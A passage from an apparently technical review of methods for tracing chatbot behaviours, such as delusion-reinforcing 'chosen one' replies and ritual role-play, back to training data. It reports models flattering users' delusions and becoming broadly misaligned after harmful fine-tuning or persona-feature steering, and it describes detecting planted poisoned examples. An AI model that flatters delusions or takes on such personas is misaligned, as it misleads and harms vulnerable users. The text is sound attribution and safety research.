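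In one case study, a user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while preventing Qwen's activations from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis. This time Qwen hedged and did not reinforce the delusion, which is good evidence that drift along the axis contributed to its original responses.

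The axis is too broad for tracing documents, though. Pirates and comedians are also far from the Assistant, so a search for documents at that end would return jokes along with prophecies. The vectors for "prophet" and "ritualistic" would be better starting points.

### From a direction to a ranking of documents

The simplest way to rank documents is to run the model over each one and average $v \cdot h$ over its tokens. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) calls this a vector filter. It requires no gradients, but it gives high scores to text that the model already predicts well and may have little left to learn from.

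Chen and colleagues had already proposed a correction for fine-tuning data, called the projection difference. For a training prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the model first writes its own answer $y'$. The score is then

$$\text{PD} = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where $a$ is the activation for that answer. Suppose, in an invented example, that $v$ measures ceremonial language. A prompt asks for a spell for a fantasy game, and the training answer scores 6.0, but the model's own answer already scores 5.5. Another prompt asks about the phases of the moon. The training answer welcomes the user into a lunar order and scores 2.5, while the model's own answer scores 0. The vector filter ranks the spell higher, but the projection difference is 0.5 for the spell and 2.5 for the moon. Training on the moon example would probably change the model more.

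Kowal and colleagues connect both scores to influence functions. Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but replaces the query's loss with the strength of a concept, $f_v = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$. If a positive score again means that the document strengthens the behaviour, the formula becomes

$$s_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_z$$

The minus sign appears because the researcher is now looking for documents that increase an activation, not ones that reduce a loss.

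The faster scores follow from a few drastic simplifications. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations on the test prompt and on the document respond to each parameter. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta f_v = J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ and $\nabla_\theta L_z = J_z^\top \nabla_a L_z$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves

$$s_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L_z$$

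Also replacing $J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top$ with the identity leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L_z$. The vector $-\nabla_a L_z$ is the direction in which moving the activation would make the document easier to predict. Kowal and colleagues approximate this movement with $a(x,y) - a(x,y')$, which gives the projection difference. Dropping $a(x,y')$, the term for the model's own answer, gives the vector filter.

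They describe these scores as first-order approximations, but the derivation puts no limit on the error. The second replacement in effect assumes that learning from the document would change the activation on the test prompt in the same way as it changes the activation on the document. This is plausible when the prompt and the document are similar, but much less plausible when they differ.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained slanted opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples by their predicted effect on an "evil" or a sycophantic trait, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again. Concept Influence generally separated good from bad examples better than ordinary influence functions. The fast scores worked well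 when the training examples resembled the test questions, but on the mathematics data the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These times exclude the preparation of the Hessian, so the vector filter's real advantage is more than the twentyfold difference in the table.

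The fast method also did well on the OpenAssistant conversations, which were written by people. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

Using a concept also changed which topics looked influential. For a violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions favoured clusters about tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence favoured clusters about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. A researcher studying the Molech replies could expect a similar benefit, since a direction for initiation should be less sensitive to the promise of a PDF. But all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning data and concerns evil and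 sycophantic answers. A web page about demons differs from a chat reply much more than one set of chat answers differs from another, so the fast scores are hardest to trust for pretraining data.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, match examples without first defining a concept. Their method, RepT, joins the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the answer into one vector, then ranks training examples by cosine similarity to the bad output. When they planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of RepT's top ten results were planted, compared with 90.4% for the next best method and 0.1% for a standard influence function.

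These scores are nearly perfect, but the task was well suited to the method. The planted examples were made to induce one specific behaviour, and they stood out from the ordinary instructions around them. Pretraining text about initiations blends into fantasy, religion and self-help, and most of it lacks the boundary between prompt and answer where RepT takes its measurements.

### The features behind misaligned personas

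The closest published attempt to trace a character back to pretraining text concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrowly harmful fine-tuning. It builds on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, work done at OpenAI by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with one feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

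The texts that most strongly activated this feature were largely quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice then amplified them. They trained the SAE on part of GPT-4o's own pretraining data but took the example texts from WebText, an open collection, so the documents shown came from a proxy corpus even though the model's developer ran the study.

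In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. They then subtracted the second copy's feature activations from the first's to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17–35% of the time, depending on the model and field.

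Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusals and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 promising features by their labels and steered the well-behaved copies with each. GPT-4o-mini scored 240 answers per test. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest, a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never had such an effect.

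Two of the features involve grandiosity. Steering with Gemma 2's "Megalomaniacal Declarations" feature made up to 35.88% of answers misaligned, including "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Subtracting it from the copy trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 0.42%. Steering with Llama's "Propagandistic Praise" feature, which responds to extravagant praise and self-aggrandising titles, made 24.58% of answers misaligned.

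These features are related to grandiose escalation but probably distinct from it. The megalomaniac demands worship for himself, whereas the model in the chosen-one cases exalts the user. "Propagandistic Praise" may be closer, but the judge scored harm, so it is unknown whether steering with it makes Llama tell users they have a mission.

Vetter and colleagues next looked for documents that activate 23 of the features. They sampled one million web documents from Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each feature, they ranked the documents by its average activity over all tokens. The top documents fell into three loose groups: dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and a style of mockery or rule-breaking that appeared across many subjects. Many were blogs, political opinion pieces and character descriptions from fan sites.

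As a check, they fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated a feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the top-ranked documents usually moved the model in the intended direction. A comparison with random documents would have made this check more convincing.

They then tested whether such documents can cause misalignment. For each of three features, they took the top 50,000 documents and filtered them. A model then wrote a user prompt that each remaining document could answer, and they kept the 1,000 pairs that scored highest for quality and harmful content. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but preserved the human text. In another, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new prompt and answer, using the document only as inspiration. The table compares these versions with random documents, all using 1,000 examples and the higher learning rate.

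| Training text | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Incoherent | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, high activation | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Human-written, random | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
| Synthetic, from high-activation text | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic, from random text | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |

The human-written documents mostly damaged the models' ability to answer at all. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment and less incoherence, and also worked across models. At an intermediate learning rate, Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training on pairs from documents that Vetter and colleagues had selected with Gemma 3's feature.

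They conclude that a document's subject isn't enough, and that the question-and-answer format or a language model's phrasing also matters. The comparison between human-written and synthetic text supports this, although it can't separate format from phrasing. They also conclude that the selected content accounts for most of the misalignment from the synthetic pairs. The table supports this better for Gemma 3, where random text produced 38% as much misalignment as selected text, than for Gemma 2, where it produced 60% as much.

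When results from both models and two learning rates were pooled, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with selected text as with random text (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger, because the 240 answers in each test came from one fine-tuned model and eight questions.

The comparison has another weakness. The selected documents were filtered by whether they activated the feature and by a language model's score for harmful content, while the random ones were filtered by neither. So the extra misalignment may come partly from the harmfulness filter. Applying that filter to 50,000 random documents would show how much the feature itself contributed.

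### Did these documents teach the model the feature?

A document can strongly activate a feature it did not help create, as a page published after the model's training could. Vetter and colleagues say that their attribution is correlational. It finds the kind of text that activates a feature, and it is reasonable to guess that the model learned the feature from similar text. But the guess may be wrong for a feature that combines several sources. A model might learn solemn address from sermons and secret ranks from histories of Freemasonry, and the combined feature might then respond most strongly to fantasy novels, which contain both.

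Averaging over tokens also favours some documents for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose the feature's activity is 8 throughout a 500-token initiation scene in a 10,000-token novel, and zero in the rest of the novel. The novel's average is 0.4, so it would rank far below an advertisement for a tarot reading with an activity of 3 throughout, although the novel has the better example of an initiation.

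Dolma 3 is also only a proxy for the four models' own corpora, so its proportions of different kinds of text may differ from theirs. Sampling the 24 topics equally changed those proportions further. Equal sampling helps find rare kinds of text, but the researcher has to reweight the results before estimating how much of the relevant training text came from fan sites.

The failed fine-tuning is weak evidence that the human-written documents were unimportant in pretraining. Fine-tuning a chat model on a thousand web pages poorly reproduces the effect of pretraining on trillions of tokens. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining forms the persona and that the synthetic pairs only attach it to the assistant role. If so, the human-written documents could have been essential to forming the persona even though fine-tuning on them does not attach it to that role. Wang and colleagues had seen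 a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on human-written data only if it also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand.

The scoring also made an effect harder to see, because an incoherent answer could not count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the human-written documents produced misalignment about 7% of the time in Gemma 3, compared with 3% for random documents. In Gemma 2, the rates were about 9% for the human-written documents and 11% for random ones. These figures are too noisy to show whether the human-written documents had an effect.

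The success of the synthetic pairs is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote them and could add what it had learned about villains in training, so the pairs may have contained harmful patterns that the web documents lacked.

### Building an initiation feature

To adapt this method to grandiose escalation, a researcher should start with OLMo, because its actual training data is searchable. She should also define two directions. An "initiation" direction would respond when a reply invites the user into a rite, as ChatGPT's Molech replies mostly did. A "chosen one" direction would respond when a reply gives the user a special status or mission, as Gemini's alleged talk of a secret war did. A single direction might mix two behaviours with different sources.

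To find the initiation direction, she can ask the model to answer the same questions twice, once as a priest addressing a novice and once as an encyclopedia. The questions should cover gardening and tax as well as ancient gods, or the direction will partly measure subject matter. She also needs answers that share only part of the trait, such as a historian's description of a rite, a recipe that addresses the reader as "you", and ordinary praise. If the recipe scores as high on the direction as an initiation does, the direction is measuring direct address.

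A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reveal traits that a researcher didn't think to contrast. Standard SAEs process each token separately, which makes it harder to capture a trait of a whole reply. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn. On one prompt, their features captured the outline format, the automotive subject and the concern with safety rules, while a standard SAE's features captured only the outline and individual words. Turn averages are therefore promising for identifying register, although the example didn't involve mysticism.

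Vetter and colleagues found their features by comparing a misaligned copy of a model with a well-behaved one, but no such pair exists for escalation. The researcher could instead take conversations that begin with a cue word, compare them with matched ones that begin with a neutral word, and look for features that become more active before the first ceremonial reply. Features that become active only afterwards may only reflect what the model has already written.

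Feature labels also need checking, because a model shown ten fantasy passages may write "fantasy" and miss what else they share. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces refusals through SAE features, gives the labelling model contrasting examples and has it state what the feature does not respond to. People then re-examine every feature that matters for the result.

She should then steer with each candidate direction and with random directions of the same length. A good initiation direction would raise the escalation score when she adds it during a plain conversation and lower the score when she subtracts it during an escalating one. The replies must also remain coherent, because a judge can score vague nonsense as mystical.

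Ranking the corpus is worthwhile only after that. Vetter and colleagues needed up to about eight days to scan one million documents with Gemma 3 27B. At that rate, OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take about 70 years. A smaller model and more GPUs would help, but she would probably still have to sample from each cluster, as with influence functions. Scoring passages of about 500 tokens would keep a long novel's initiation scenes from being averaged out over the whole book. She can also give the model the opening of a passage, let it write its own continuation, and subtract that continuation's score from the original's. This adapts the projection difference to text without prompts.

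Researchers can then run the full Concept Influence calculation on the highest-scoring passages and a random sample from the same clusters. If game lore activates the initiation direction strongly but has no more influence on it than the random passages do, the model recognises initiations in game lore without having learned much about them there, at least late in training. If the lore has both high activation and high influence, it is a good candidate for a retraining experiment.

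## Retraining without chosen documents, and what it reveals about the other methods

Even if game lore shares vocabulary with a mystical reply, has a high influence score and strongly activates an initiation feature, the model might have escalated without training on it. Researchers can test this directly with data ablation, by retraining the model without the lore and counting how often the new model escalates.

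Nobody seems to have published an experiment that retrains a model without mystical, occult or role-play text. The nearest experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI from the training data and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything. The model trained on everything gave misaligned answers more often, so removing a theme from pretraining can change how a model behaves. Work on religious text has added documents instead. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining on spiritual texts and found that this reduced the models' spiritual biases, but they did not study escalation. The evidence on how well attribution predicts the effects of retraining therefore comes from other behaviours, mainly grammar, factual recall and toxicity.

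### A design with 51 training runs

The researcher needs an open corpus such as Dolma, which she sorts into clusters by website, topic and style. Eight clusters would cover most explanations of the known cases: game lore, fantasy novels, role-play forums, occult manuals, New Age blogs, scripture and its commentaries, conspiracy sites, and fiction about AI. She should define the clusters before she sees any results, and check by hand how much lore her filter misses. If a thousand wiki pages slip through, the model could still learn the behaviour from them, which would make the lore look unnecessary.

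If she removes a cluster without replacing it, the new model trains on less text. If she replaces it with ordinary web pages, the share of web text rises, and any change in the replies might come from that. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the same confound for mathematical text. It is safer to draw the replacement proportionally from all the remaining text, so that no single part of the corpus grows much. This matters because different kinds of text can interact. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates that code and mathematics together contribute more than the sum of their separate effects, while mathematics and books may interfere with each other.

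If the corpus has no unused text, some documents have to repeat. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* had 453.5 billion unique tokens for a first stage of 500 billion, so about 9% of that stage was repetition. That much repetition is probably harmless. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, using the same mathematical text two or four times instead of fresh mathematical text barely changed how well the model predicted scientific papers and news.

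Each cluster needs several runs because the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, affects the resulting model. Three seeds for each of the eight clusters make 24 runs. Each of these has a control run, in which she removes the same number of tokens at random and replaces them in the same way. Three runs on the full corpus bring the total to 51. The controls show how much the escalation rate changes when any text of that size is replaced. If it often changes by 2 points, a 2-point drop after removing the lore is not evidence that the lore contributed to escalation.

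All 51 models then go through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO suit this design because both can use a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so removing the lore would also change its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts these later changes as part of an item's effect, which is reasonable but makes the result harder to interpret. She should also test every model before post-training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested how chat models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, but did not establish whether their tendencies came from pretraining text or from alignment.

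Suppose the escalation rate is about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seeds. She compares three runs trained without the lore to their three controls, using all 51 runs to estimate the variation. A difference then has to reach about 3.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. If all the random controls give similar rates, she can pool them, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 points. But testing eight clusters makes false alarms more likely, and correcting for this raises the threshold to about 3.5 points.

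Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 80 hours on one modern GPU, and all 51 runs would take a little over 4,000 GPU-hours. That is less than Dai and colleagues used to validate their scores for grammar. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of the smaller OLMo 2 models, the 51 runs would take about 6 million GPU-hours.

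### When one cluster can replace another

However many seeds she uses, this design can still miss clusters that substitute for each other, as game lore and occult manuals did in the earlier example. Here is another invented case:

| Training data | Escalation rate |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 20% |
| Without A | 19% |
| Without B | 18% |
| Without A and B | 6% |

Removing cluster A alone lowers the total by 1 point and removing cluster B alone lowers it by 2, both too little for the 51 runs to detect reliably, although together they account for 14 of the 20 points. A accounts for 1 point when B is present and 12 when B has been removed, an average of 6.5. The same calculation gives 7.5 for B, and the two averages, called Shapley values in game theory, add up to the full 14.

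Testing every pair among eight clusters would take another 28 conditions, or 84 runs with three seeds each. Tossing a coin in each run to decide whether to remove each cluster is more efficient. About a quarter of the runs then lack both A and B, and every run is informative about all eight clusters. With 51 runs, the standard error of a cluster's average effect could fall to about 0.6 points, half of what it is when she compares three runs with 24 pooled controls. But a typical run lacks four of the eight clusters, so the models are less like the one whose behaviour she wants to explain.

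Substitution also happens in real training data. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports ablations of the preference data for OLMo-3.1-32B. Researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and scored its ability to notice the concept as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The score was 14.4 points with all the data and 14.2 without the code examples. Training on code alone gave 8.3, which suggests that code can contribute to the behaviour even though removing it barely changed the score.

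The paper concludes that no single domain was necessary or sufficient. The multilingual examples look like an exception, because training on them alone gave 14.9 and removing them caused the largest drop, to 8.3. The uncertainties are around 2 points, so most of the other differences between removals could be noise.

### Influence functions on a problem with a known answer

Sindlinger and colleagues used ablation to check influence functions. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that had it. If only the first model learned the pattern, it must have learned it from those sentences, so an influence function should rank them highly.

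Their GPT-2-type models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They compared BM25 with three influence methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. Each method ranked about 5 million sentences by influence contrast. The table gives precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

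| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed corpus | up to 35% | lower |
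| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

BM25 scored perfectly on the reflexive test sentences, but they are easy for a method that matches words. They come in pairs that can differ in a single word, such as "himself" and "herself", and nearly any sentence containing that word has the pattern. BM25 would find "Molech" just as easily, but no single word marks the shift from answering a question to starting an initiation. Influence functions did well on the sentences with "there", which are probably a better comparison for that shift because their words are common and the pattern lies in how they combine.

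Many of the misses were relevant. For facts such as the capital of France, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. For "The boy hurt himself", the model could also learn from a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee". Such sentences may be real sources. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues, who found that removing the most influential sentences outside the target pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Precision therefore understates how well the methods work, though it's hard to say by how much.

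Removing facts from the training corpus had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact and, for less common names, every sentence that mentioned either. They tested only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. Accuracy fell 3.7 points from 18.8% on the openly licensed corpus and 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia.

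The underlying changes are larger than these net figures. Of 3,221 facts tested with Wikipedia, the full model recalled 261 that the filtered model did not. The net loss of 3.2 points implies that the filtered model recalled about 160 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to weaker competition between answers. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model could more easily give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Removing documents might affect escalation in the same way. A model trained without the lore might draw its rites from occult manuals more often, so that its vocabulary changed but its rate of escalation didn't.

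These results come from one seed per training budget and from models much smaller than any current chatbot. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences. A tendency to treat the user as an initiate probably has sources spread more widely through the training data, which would make them harder to filter out and trace.

### Removing the data behind a circuit

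Influence functions have more clearly succeeded in predicting which data speeds up learning. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. They replaced the query loss in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head does this, and used only the head's parameters.

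Chen and colleagues used four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models whose training can be repeated in the original order. They scored the influence of every training sample from the period in which the heads form, then repeated the training with changes. When they ignored the gradients of the high-influence samples, at most 10% of the data, the heads formed later or more weakly. Ignoring the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Using the high-influence samples twice made the heads form sooner.

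This is stronger evidence than a precision score, because acting on the scores changed the model in the predicted direction. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the high-influence samples, and they became noticeably stronger when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the data. The high-influence samples seem to have affected only how fast the heads developed, although the paper describes them as necessary for that development. Removing ritual text might likewise only delay escalation, so the researcher should test her models at several points in training.

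The high-influence samples were mostly highly repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX, the format mathematicians use for papers. Someone searching for text that resembles the outputs would not start there. Changing the heads also changed the models' ability to learn from their context. Long conversations escalate partly because the model picks up patterns from earlier turns, so some of the data behind that escalation could be just as unrelated to mysticism. This is speculative, since the largest retrained model had 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues also scored data for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them.

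### What an influence score predicts

In ordinary neural networks, influence scores often don't match the results of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides this discrepancy into five parts.

Most of it came from three differences between what the scores describe and what retraining does:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while an influence function starts from the finished model.
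- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Nothing does this in retraining.
- Because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, part of the change after more training comes from the extra training, not from the missing document.

The remaining two parts are errors in the usual sense. Influence functions treat a curved response as a straight line, and programs solve the equations only approximately. For most networks, both errors were much smaller than the other parts.

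Bae and colleagues defined the quantity that the scores do estimate, and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a model whose training ended at parameters $\theta^s$, giving a document $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ leads to

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L_z(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

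Here $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on training item $i$ have moved from those of the finished model, and the last term penalises changes to the parameters.

One test on handwritten digits used 20 deletions for each network, each removing one random training image. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
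|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores mostly predicted the PBRF well but barely predicted the results of retraining from scratch. With only 20 deletions per network, each correlation is a rough estimate. Removing one image among thousands also has such a small effect that random variation can easily hide it.

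Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually have in mind. That is a good defence when the aim is to find mislabelled images, but it helps less with the Warhammer explanation, which is about what ChatGPT would be like if the lore had never been in its corpus. Influence is also harder to estimate for clusters than for single documents. As Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, the straight-line approximation became much less accurate, and the gap between training from scratch and training from the finished model grew.

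Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, object that retraining has no single outcome to predict, because each random seed gives a different model. They propose predicting how the whole distribution of possible models would change. In a toy regression, they found one data point whose removal barely shifted the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

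The same could happen with escalation. Suppose three models trained on the full corpus escalate in 19%, 20% and 21% of conversations, and three trained without New Age blogs escalate in 5%, 20% and 35%. The average is the same, but the difference would matter a lot to a developer who can afford only one training run. The 51-run design would be poor at finding such effects, because with three seeds the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

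The scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common attribution methods gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. An influence ranking of mystical documents from one OLMo model may therefore partly reflect when they appeared in training.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence function scores approximate the result of tracing a document's effect through a long training run. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, so the usual derivation's assumption that it does may matter less than it seemed.

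Summed scores also miss substitution between clusters. With A and B, the separate effects add up to 3 points and the joint effect is 14. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. If removing document $i$ shifts the parameters by $\delta_i$, expanding the target $f$ to second order gives

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i \nabla f^\top \delta_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} \delta_i^\top\, \nabla^2 f\, \delta_j$$

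The first term is the usual summed score. The pairwise term is large when two documents shift the parameters in similar directions and the target is strongly curved along those directions. On six combinations of dataset and small model, the two terms together predicted the results of retraining without a group of documents substantially better than the summed score alone. Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B, in a setting where ordinary influence scores did worse than random choice. It beat the earlier methods on five of seven tasks.

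The formula still adds up the parameter shifts, as if removing one document did not change what the model learns from another. Clusters that can fully replace each other violate that assumption, so the correction might capture only part of a 14-point effect. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also estimates group effects, but it tests them against the PBRF rather than against retrained models, so good agreement would not settle the Warhammer question.

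### Better scores from the training path and from single tokens

Trajectory methods, such as MAGIC, track a document's effect through training, so in principle they can detect a book that mattered only early on. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the largest error in their set-up came from using formulas that assume plain gradient descent. Nearly all language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step.

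They derived a version for AdamW and compared its predictions with real removals. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

These figures are much better than those of Bae and colleagues, but the target is also easier. Deng and colleagues removed an example from one step and kept the rest of the run the same, which eliminates most of the randomness between runs. The error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. Pretraining combines high learning rates with a very large number of steps, so these methods are worst at estimating early influences, even though those influences are what make the methods attractive.

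In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that make attribution scores fail. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's recall of the right documents fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the recall of TRAK, another influence method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding documents that copied the question's format but covered a different subject reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. Both conditions probably hold for Molech, since thousands of documents contain similar ritual language and many Bible dictionaries use the question's words without its register.

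One cause is the loss function. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

A token the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, while one at 50% counts for half. After "In the name of all that is", the word "holy" is almost certain, so it would add little to a document's score even if the model had learned the oath from that document. Switching to log-odds removes this factor. Yu and colleagues also averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that hundreds of irrelevant words would not dilute the score of a few relevant ones. In one setting, the two changes together raised the recall of a plain gradient dot product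 from 0.01 to 1.00.

They then tested the log-odds change on real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. The drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is good evidence that the new scores find documents that affect the model's answers. However, the test used fine-tuning and one-token answers, and a rite of several hundred words has no single token that serves as the answer.

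### Using scores to choose experiments

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that scores can be useful without being exact, and that developers should treat a ranking as a source of hypotheses about which properties of text matter, then test those hypotheses by changing the data. A score that correctly identifies a useful property in half of all cases could still be worth computing if somebody runs the test.

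In their main example, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the text behind toxic outputs from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxic passages had scored highly, but so had shared function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When they subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and penalised only the 2% of tokens in the densest high-scoring groups, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

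So an inaccurate ranking led to an effective intervention, but only after the first attempt failed and the researchers worked out why. Matlin and colleagues caution that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the reason for it was right. If removing Warhammer text stopped the Molech rituals, for instance, the filter might have worked because it also caught other stories about demons. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, and say their position fails if attribution can't beat simpler ways of choosing data at the same total compute.

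Two other trials take less compute. A developer can continue training a late checkpoint with and without a cluster of documents, or use unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress what it knows. Both are poor substitutes for retraining without the cluster, because the late trial can't undo what the model learned from the cluster earlier, and behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return after training on unrelated facts. They still seem good enough for deciding which clusters to test with a full set of runs.

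### From small models to the largest ones

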